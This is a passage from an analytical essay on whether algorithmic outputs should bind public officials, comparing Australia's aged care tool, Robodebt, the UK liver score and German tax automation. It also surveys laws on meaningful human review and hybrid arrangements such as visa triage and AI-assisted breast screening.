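Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published his report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a *Guardian* report, adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's argument, which relied on the assessors' clinical judgement to make the algorithm's inputs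 reliable.

He criticised how the department designed, explained and supervised the system, and concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The same article says many results were inappropriate, but without a clinical test nobody knows how many.

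Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". A department official had written a year earlier that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine its equations. Both were partly right, because experts can examine this kind of model, but the public could not see how this one worked. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

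One of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate had already passed a bill to restore assessors' discretion on 2 July, with the support of the Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to ask for a new assessment. The bill had not become law when Anderson reported.

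Neither Anderson's recommendation nor the Senate's vote shows that assessors' overrides would improve the results on average. That would depend on how often the overridden results were wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Aged Care Insite describes the bill as a remedy for cases where the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If assessors mostly move people up and the budget stays the same, other people will wait longer, and an assessor deciding one person's case can't see who they are. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for help at the level they already had approval for, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story.

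The government has defended the system. Rae called its results faster, more equitable and fairer, and Mark Butler, the health minister, said a royal commission on aged care had recommended it. In 2021 that commission did recommend replacing two separate programmes with one assessment process, but a person could still make the final decision in such a process. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the features that may be undermining the programme's aim of helping people stay at home.

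The government plans to create a review route for exceptional circumstances rather than restore the override, and expects the route to open in January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer results they think are wrong to the department, but they still won't be able to change them. Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, due in the first half of 2027. In November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including a change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The committee extended its inquiry by a year.

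### Robodebt

Critics of the aged care tool often compare it with Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Anderson found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. One was that people affected by automated decisions should be able to seek review and get an explanation in plain language, and that the rules and algorithms should be public. The other was that a public body should monitor and audit such decisions.

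Robodebt calculated welfare debts using simple arithmetic, not AI. Australians on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on those earnings. The scheme compared these reports with the annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the software divided the annual income evenly among 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

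Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and receives benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 (13 × A$2,000) over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The arithmetic is right, but an annual total can't show what she earned in any one fortnight. Averaging works only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because they don't have one.

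Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find payslips, sometimes from several years earlier, to disprove the debt. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office found that the software could calculate a debt accurately if people supplied correct pay records. This was true but a weak defence, because the scheme did most harm to people who couldn't supply them.

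Members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals decided in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government accepted those decisions but kept using the method for everyone else. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement for the victims in 2021, he noted that the government had demanded about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

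Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might not comply with the law.

The comparison with aged care is partly fair, because in both cases the government made an output binding without testing whether it was right, told the public little about how it worked, and left it to the people affected to challenge mistakes. But the aged care algorithm follows the Rules and uses information a trained person has collected about each applicant. A good clinical review might find that it works well, whereas no review could have found that averaging did.

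A system can also become unlawful if it isn't updated when the law changes. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports another of Anderson's investigations, into software that cancelled unemployed people's income support. Parliament had passed a law requiring officials to consider individual circumstances before cancelling a payment, but two agencies failed to update their systems, which consistently applied the old rule. Anderson found that the agencies had acted contrary to law.

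### Ranking patients for a liver

The UK's liver allocation score has much better evidence behind it. Until 2018 a donated liver usually went to a transplant centre, whose clinicians chose one of their own patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation, then introduced a national ranking for most livers from brain-dead donors. For each liver, statistical models estimate how long each patient would live over the next five years with and without a transplant. The difference is the patient's *transplant benefit score*, and the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score.

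A surgeon can decline a liver offered to her patient, but she can't claim it for a patient lower on the list. Some patients in immediate danger are outside the ranking, and transplant centres still choose who gets many of the livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. So the score is binding for one group of livers, and clinicians have some room to help patients it ranks too low.

The dispute is about age, and the five-year limit is one reason for it. Take two invented patients who could both use the same liver:

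| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Years lived in the next five, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Benefit over five years | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Total years lived without a transplant | 6 | 2 |
| Total years lived with a transplant | 35 | 10 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 29 | 8 |

The older patient gets the liver because the score only counts the first five years. If the score counted the whole lifetime, the younger patient would get the liver. The predictions could be perfectly accurate in both cases.

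There are good arguments for giving a liver to the older patient and for giving it to the younger one. The older patient is more likely to die soon, and the younger one may have time to wait for another liver. Predictions for the next five years are also more reliable than predictions for the next thirty. But a woman of 30 who misses several livers because older patients get priority may become too ill for a transplant, and she would lose more years of life if she died. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, no matter how ill they were.

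Attia and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that the score moved livers from younger patients to older ones, that death rates became more equal across age groups, and that fewer people died in the short term while waiting. This is difficult for critics because if the NHS let surgeons override the ranking to help younger patients, some older patients would die who would otherwise have lived.

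NHS Blood and Transplant compared different ranking rules in simulations before it chose this one. The simulations compared the score with other policies on an outcome that matters, and nobody has reported doing that for the aged care tool. They did not test the model against surgeons' own predictions, and they had the usual gap in the evidence, since nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the operation. Specialists and statisticians chose the five-year limit, and most patients probably did not know that it mattered.

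### Automated tax assessment in Germany

Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue an income tax assessment without any official looking at the return. The taxpayer declares income and expenses, and employers and insurers send their own figures electronically. Software checks these figures, applies the tax tables and issues a bill or refund. The assessment is binding unless someone changes it.

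An official handles the return if a risk filter flags it or if it belongs to a random sample. Taxpayers can also send their return to an official by writing an explanation in a special field on the form. The rent fund's form in Joan Dunne's case had no such field. In the tax system's first years, most returns still went to an official.

Anyone who disagrees with a German tax assessment has a month to object, free of charge. The finance ministry reports about three million objections in an ordinary year, and around two-thirds succeed at least in part. These figures cover all assessments, including those that officials made themselves. The ministry explains that many objections succeed because the taxpayer sends in a missing receipt or declaration, not because the office made a mistake.

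Two-thirds is a little higher than the 59% of completed aged care reviews that led to a change, yet few Germans regard tax assessment as a scandal. One reason is that taxpayers can usually see what went wrong. If the office left out €500 of travel costs, a taxpayer can find the line on the assessment, send proof and work out the refund she should get. An older Australian who gets level 3 instead of level 5 can't do a similar calculation from the notice she receives. It is also easier to refund money later than to make up for months without nursing.

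Accuracy is also simpler here. Once the facts are settled, the tax tables give one amount, which an accountant can check. Only the risk filter makes predictions, and it determines who looks at a return, not how much tax is due. Voters can argue about the rates at an election without having to reconstruct them from training data. Some tax questions depend on judgment, such as whether a trip was for work or pleasure, and these are the most likely to need the special field or an official.

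### Testing the argument against the four cases

The argument for binding output applies only to systems that decide more accurately than the people they replace. The four systems differ in how well they meet that condition and in much else:

| | Accuracy shown beforehand? | Who chose the values? | Could people correct errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged care tool | No | Ministers and officials, partly in published Rules | On review, but not by the assessor |
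| Robodebt | No, and lawyers had raised doubts | Ministers and officials, contrary to the law | Only if recipients disproved the debt |
| Liver score | Partly, in simulations of ranking rules | Transplant specialists and statisticians | Clinicians have some other routes, but can't change the ranking |
| German tax assessment | The calculation is easy to check | Parliament | Yes, before and after the assessment |

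Robodebt provides almost no evidence about whether an accurate system should bind officials. Someone who believes it should can consistently condemn Robodebt, because averaging income was a worse way to establish a debt than looking at payslips. The aged care tool doesn't provide an answer either, since nobody knows whether it is more accurate than the assessors. A supporter of binding output should have opposed the tool's introduction in November 2025 for lack of evidence.

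These two cases support a more practical objection. Governments would have to apply the rule that outputs become binding once they have proved more accurate, and governments want to save money and process cases quickly. Australia twice made outputs binding without that proof, the second time after a royal commission had explained what went wrong the first time. This is a reason to have someone outside the department check the evidence before officials lose their discretion. The cases are only modest evidence that governments usually get this wrong, because failed schemes attract inquiries and successful ones rarely do.

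If reviewers in the aged care system can correct only the answers on the form, a person whose answers are all correct but who is assigned the wrong level has no remedy until the government changes the Rules. This is true however accurate the tool is on average.

German tax assessment shows that people will accept binding output on a very large scale when applying the rules takes little judgment and it is easy to object. It is weak evidence about whether they would accept binding predictions, because the tax tables don't predict anything.

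The liver score comes closest to the disputed case. It predicts an outcome that doctors and patients care about, some evidence supports it, and the NHS has to refuse someone however it allocates the organs. The strongest complaint is about the score's five-year limit, which is a value choice that better predictions would not settle. Letting surgeons override the score would not settle it well either, because a surgeon knows her own patient but not the others on the national list. If the limit is unfair to young people, the NHS has to change it for all of them.

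The Australian review due in 2027 could test the aged care tool in a similar way by comparing both the algorithm and ordinary assessors with the consensus of independent clinicians. If the algorithm were closer to that consensus, the department would have the evidence it lacked when it removed the override.

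## What the law requires of human decision-makers

Australian assessors had to accept the aged care tool's results because ministers had written its criteria into the Aged Care Rules. In many other places, a public body that wanted to bind its staff this way would have to comply with laws that protect human decision-making. These laws set out how much a tool's output must influence a decision before special duties apply, what a human reviewer must be able to do, and which decisions a computer may make alone.

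Some of these laws require a system to be reasonably accurate, but none makes the system's authority depend on whether it is more accurate than the officials it would replace. A council that proved its model was far better than its officers at predicting evictions would gain no extra legal power to make the model's predictions binding.

### When an output counts as the decision

The best-known test is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

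The GDPR covers public bodies as well as companies, though a separate directive with a similar rule covers police and criminal courts. A European council with a rent fund would normally need a law authorising automation, because its applicants have no contract with it and someone about to lose her home is hardly free to refuse consent.

Under 2018 guidance from EU data protection regulators, a council's refusals would still be "solely" automated if an officer only clicked "confirm" on each one. The guidance requires human review to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, finding that the company had deactivated drivers' accounts by solely automated decisions because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

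In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered another way to avoid the law's requirements. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

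The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing a score with such a determining role is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

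Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that this result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same model could therefore count as making decisions in one city and only supplying information in another, depending on how closely officials follow it. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a body like the rent fund, which both calculates the score and uses it, because the court was worried about a gap between two organisations and the council would hold all the information itself.

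How often people follow a score is an imperfect measure of its influence, as Kentucky's bail recommendation showed. A test based on whether people nearly always follow an output would exclude that recommendation, but it could include a system that careful officials follow only because it is nearly always right.

Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected to the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

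The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. For now, the existing Article 22 applies. The proposed change to the contract exception would make little difference to most public bodies, because they rely on laws rather than contracts.

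### Lower thresholds in California and Colorado

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It also requires a person to corroborate the result when employers rely "primarily" on such a system.

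The act doesn't define "primarily". But once someone shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This matters because a dismissed worker can't see how much weight a manager gave to a score. The act covers public bodies only as employers. A Californian city would have to follow it when dismissing a caseworker, but not when refusing someone a grant.

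Colorado has set a lower threshold. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies when technology is used to "materially influence" an important decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. An output meets that test if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result.

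ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the act has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews. It thinks an organisation might still fall outside the act if its staff look at every output and the facts behind it and then use their own judgment. Whether staff did so could be hard to establish in a single case. Lee and colleagues needed thousands of applications to test whether a score influenced university admissions officers, and an applicant who has seen only her own rejection could not run such a test. The act lets Colorado's attorney general adopt rules with presumptions and examples, which could help her.

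It is unclear whether the act binds public bodies. It lists essential government services and public benefits among the fields it covers, but most of its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and it doesn't specify whether that includes a state agency or a county. It also exempts activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so some of the systems that welfare agencies use to choose whom to investigate could be exempt even if the agencies themselves are covered.

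### A score that may inform a sentence but not determine it

American courts have their own version of the test. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

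The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider a score when assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also carry warnings, including that the method is a trade secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that the ruling allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it.

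Under State v. Loomis, a binding risk score for sentencing would be unlawful in Wisconsin, however accurate it was. It is much less clear that the ruling prevents an advisory score from deciding sentences in practice. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the state Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but his claim could not be tested because he had already seen the score.

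Requiring judges to give independent reasons doesn't solve this problem, since they can nearly always find some in the charge and the defendant's record. A judge who detains a defendant mainly because ignoring the recommendation could hurt her career can still justify the decision by truthfully writing that the charge is serious and that he has missed court before.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

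A law that requires a person to take part in a decision also has to define what taking part means. The usual phrase is *meaningful human review*, which is review by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to change the result. Colorado's act defines the phrase. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions by businesses, define a qualifying reviewer similarly.

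The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to their use, and it classes many public uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act also requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

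| | Authority | Understanding | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's act | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Has training, and knows the output's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors | Must consider relevant primary evidence that is available |
| California's privacy regulations | Can change the decision | Must understand and evaluate the output | Must consider relevant information |
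| Article 14 of the AI Act | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Understands the system's abilities and limits, and can interpret the output | No explicit requirement |

The last column matters most for catching mistakes. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who had only the facts the model used could not tell when it was badly wrong. Colorado's reviewer has to look at the evidence itself, which in a case like Joan Dunne's might be her tenancy agreement and her landlord's letters. Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system be able to override it, but an agency could meet the article's wording while showing its staff only the form and the score.

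Colorado also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". Article 14 says that people who oversee a system should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Both provisions address a real problem but are hard to enforce, because the file can look the same whether the reviewer checked the output or just accepted it.

The No Robo Bosses Act has a weaker requirement to consider other information. The employer must have a person corroborate the decision with the data used to produce the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. Because of the word "or", the reviewer may rely only on the system's own data. An earlier version of the bill required an independent investigation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

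Suppose a city's software tracks its garbage trucks and recommends a warning for a driver whose truck stood still for 50 minutes. The reviewer finds the 50 minutes in the GPS log and confirms the warning. The data were accurate and she corroborated them, but she would have needed to speak to the driver to learn that he had stopped because a burst water main had closed the road. The act forbids the employer to use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, but a reviewer who sees only the log has no reason to find the output incomplete.

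### When the review happens, and when the rules apply

Colorado's definition is strong, but the act doesn't require anyone to review a decision before it takes effect. A person who gets a bad result may ask for meaningful human review afterwards, and the organisation must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the act applied to the rent fund, the council could make refusals binding on officers as long as Dunne could appeal in this way. She could also have a mistake in her recorded income corrected, but the act expressly excludes predictions and scores from the right to correction.

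"Commercially reasonable" is an odd standard for a public benefit, since a benefits office doesn't sell anything. Colorado's Department of Law proposed rules in August 2026 that would narrow the exception. According to the law firm Duane Morris, an organisation that refuses a review would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The rules would presume that a review is reasonable if someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The organisation would also have to suspend the decision during the review where possible, and complete the review within 45 days of the request.

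The proposed rules would also make the review more independent. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone other than the original decision-maker or their subordinate. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology for the review, and would have to give reasons specific to the evidence instead of describing how the system generally works. For example, the reviewer could not just tell Dunne that "the model considers income, arrears and household size".

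By contrast, California's privacy rules on automated decisions don't apply to systems whose outputs get meaningful human review, as ZwillGen notes. This gives companies a reason to hire qualified reviewers, but also a reason to describe a hurried check as meaningful. Companies must comply by 1 January 2027 for systems already in use. The rules don't bind public agencies, because California's privacy law covers businesses.

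Most of the other rules are also still to come. Legal 500 reports that a federal court has temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the state's act, though the act remains valid. The litigation began over an earlier version of the act. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block enforcement, and the plaintiff doesn't have to file that request until Colorado has adopted its final rules.

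The AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. As first passed, the act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. The act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging.

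### Decisions that a computer may make alone

Several countries allow full automation but try to keep it away from decisions that need judgment. Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, for example when it "may" grant an extension. It has a margin of assessment when courts leave the authority to judge whether a standard is met, as when examiners mark an essay.

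This excludes fewer decisions from automation than it seems to. German courts usually treat vague legal terms as having one correct meaning that a judge can fully review, so a word like "suitable" doesn't necessarily create a margin of assessment. Separate provisions for tax and social benefits allow automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. But an authority that automates its decisions must consider relevant facts a person reports that the automatic process would not have picked up.

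New Zealand has adopted a similar principle for welfare. Its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed its final vote in Parliament in late May 2026 (New Zealand Government, 2026). Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said the welfare ministry would automate straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion". The government said the bill leaves the eligibility rules unchanged and adds legal requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight.

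The UK has relaxed its rules much more. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22. Organisations, including public bodies, may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They have to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, so a British version of the aged care tool would face more obstacles than a rent fund. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

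In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords held that an official who has discretion may adopt a policy but must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. If a statute says that an English council "may" help people in arrears, the council is open to challenge if it uses a system to refuse everyone below 0.35, whatever else they say, even if it complies with data protection law.

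Australia may have gone furthest in allowing automated decisions. In August 2026 its Parliament amended the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. The amendment reportedly allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which would include weighing up a person's circumstances as well as calculating an amount. In *Robodebt encore?*, an article on a campaigning news site, Weisenberger (2026) objects that the amendment gives decision-making power to a computer program and removes a right of appeal, though she also mentions denials about automation. If the reports are right, Australia has allowed the kind of automated decision that Germany's general rule excludes.

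Australian statutes often state that a computer's decision counts as the decision of a named official, because a court may otherwise find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that named a sum to settle his debt, and he paid it. The tax office later said that he still owed interest. Two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The CJEU, by contrast, treated SCHUFA's score as a decision without asking what anybody at SCHUFA had thought. Treating the computer's decision as an official's solves the Australian problem, but it makes the official legally responsible for decisions she has never seen.

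The CJEU said that a law authorising automated decisions in the EU must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. The law must also require measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. A European legislature could therefore make the rent fund's output binding, but only if people could appeal.

A legislature can also avoid a ban on automating discretion by removing the discretion. If the law says that the fund may help people "at serious risk of losing their homes", an official has to judge what "serious" means. If Parliament changes this to "a score of at least 0.35 on the approved model", no judgement is needed and a computer can apply the rule, even though nobody has become better at identifying serious risk. The change may be legitimate if Parliament debated the model and its target, but the ban doesn't require that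 debate.

### Reviewers with duties but little influence

An official can satisfy much of this wording and still have almost no effect on the results. Dunne's officer might have full authority to reverse the refusal, good training and access to her file, but only ninety seconds to review it. None of the definitions in Colorado, California or Article 14 sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload. In 2018 Zuiderveen Borgesius quoted a warning that people may "rubber stamp" an algorithm's decision because they lack time, context or skills. He also noted that fully and partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination.

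Colorado's proposed rules would at least make rushed reviews easier to detect, because organisations would have to record when each review took place, what evidence the reviewer had and why the reviewer upheld or changed the result. If an auditor found 40 reviews an hour, all with the same two-sentence explanation, the organisation would struggle to argue that the reviews were meaningful.

The rules also do little about officials' fear of blame. Colorado's draft comes closest to dealing with it, since it would protect reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers, but it could not protect an elected judge from voters or newspapers.

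The largest gap arises when a reviewer can correct the data but not the formula, as may be the case in Australia's aged care reviews. If the law allows a grant only to applicants who score 0.35 or more, an officer who spends an hour on Dunne's case and finds no mistake in her data has to refuse her again, whatever else the officer learns. Dunne's right to human intervention could change the result only if the law also let the officer depart from the score.

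## Arrangements between binding output and free advice

A council can let a system make some decisions and its officers make others. Officers might decide only the refusals, or only the cases in which the system's confidence is low. The council could also let officers override any output but require written reasons, limit how often they do it, or give the power only to those who have used it well. Some of these arrangements have been in use for years, while others are only proposals.

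### Automatic approval, with people deciding refusals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses this arrangement for visitor visas. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, the department piloted the system on online applications from China in 2017 and began using it regularly for them in 2018. The system now covers applications from every country. Officers wrote some of the rules, and software derived others by fitting a decision tree to past applications.

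The system approves an applicant's eligibility if the application meets the rules. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada had approved for a visit in the past ten years. An officer then does these applicants' security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. All other applications go to officers for a full review. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says its tools never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and that officers can overturn an automatic approval of eligibility.

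This arrangement protects people from being refused without human review, and it saves time. IRCC reported in 2022 that the system made the eligibility step 87% faster for simple files, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. The decision tree learned from officers' past decisions, and IRCC checks its results against full human reviews, so the system could repeat any mistakes that officers regularly make.

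The arrangement can still harm applicants whose files it leaves to officers. An officer who receives a file without an automatic approval can guess that the system did not class it as routine. To keep officers from holding this against the applicant, IRCC doesn't show them the rules or the system's analysis. IRCC also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, doubts that this works. She thinks officers look for reasons to refuse files flagged as high-risk, and points to internal figures suggesting that they spend under two minutes on each application. Lawyers mostly see the cases that went badly, so her experience can't show how common this is.

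Delay is another harm. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's impact assessment with applicants' posts on Reddit in *Is This Not Enough?*. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights as little or none, partly because the system only makes positive decisions. The applicants described a job offer that would not be held open, and a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth. Their posts can't show that the sorting caused any particular delay. But if routine applicants move faster, being classed as complex is a disadvantage. Another lawyer told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge the classification.

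The arrangement also suits visas better than rationed benefits. Suppose the rent fund has money for 250 grants and its system approves 200 applicants before an officer opens any of the other files. The officers can then help only 50 of the remaining 800 applicants, so by approving the 200, the system has in effect refused many of the others.

### Referral of doubtful cases

The system could instead decide the clear cases in both directions and refer the doubtful ones to people. A case might count as doubtful if its score is near the threshold, as Joan Dunne's 0.31 is, or if the system's data contain few similar people.

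Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications and its system would be right in 900 of them. It refers 100 cases, of which the system would get only 60 right. The system is then right in 840 of the remaining 900.

| Who decides the 100 referred cases | Correct in the other 900 | Correct in the 100 | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system (no review) | 840 | 60 | 90% |
| Reviewers who are right in 75% | 840 | 75 | 91.5% |
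| Reviewers who are right in 50% | 840 | 50 | 89% |

The reviewers improve the result if they are right in more than 60% of the referred cases. They don't have to match the system's overall 90%, because they get the cases it handles badly. If the office referred 100 cases at random instead, the system would be right in about 90 of them, and reviewers who were right in 75% would make the results worse.

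Even perfect reviewers could raise the total only to 94%, because 60 of the system's mistakes are in cases nobody referred. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a model can be confidently wrong. For one task, it calculates the results of a rule that accepts the AI's answer if the gap between its two most probable answers is large enough, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The rule had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, but the calculation reused answers people had given under another method, so nobody had worked under the rule.

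In the rent fund, a fruit picker with a good income in May might score 0.05, far from the threshold, and still lose her home in November. An office could catch more of these cases by also referring people from groups that the system is known to assess badly, and anyone who reports a fact that the form leaves out.

Referral can also change which mistakes people suffer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied AI that withholds doubtful predictions and leaves clinicians to decide those cases alone. Withholding the predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, which in medicine usually means missed disease.

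The same thing could happen in the example. Suppose the system's 40 mistakes in the referred cases would be 20 wrong refusals and 20 wrong grants, while the reviewers' 25 mistakes are all wrong refusals. Total accuracy still rises to 91.5%. But if a wrong refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrong grant, the reviewers' five extra wrong refusals outweigh the 20 wrong grants they avoid.

### What breast screening shows about referral

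Breast screening provides much better evidence than any welfare office does. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and are in short supply.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. About 90% went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so every 1,000 women required about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000.

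*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. They did 44.2% less reading, and false positives did not rise significantly. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

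The trial supports letting software decide how much human attention a case gets. It doesn't show that software should decide the easy cases alone, because a radiologist still read every image. The software also helped the radiologists read the images, so some of the gain may have come from that help rather than from how it sorted them.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a larger step towards automation, in which AI would replace one or both of the two radiologists. Radiologists and AI read the same women's images. Within the study's margin, one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did AI alone. Doctors can confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy, but a welfare office often has no comparable test of whether its system or its reviewer was right.

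### Written reasons and a later audit

An office could let its staff override any output but require a written reason, and have an auditor check some of the decisions later. Having to give a reason may discourage overrides based on hunches, and the reasons help the office find out what its system gets wrong. If 30 officers write that the form has no space for seasonal income, the managers should change the form.

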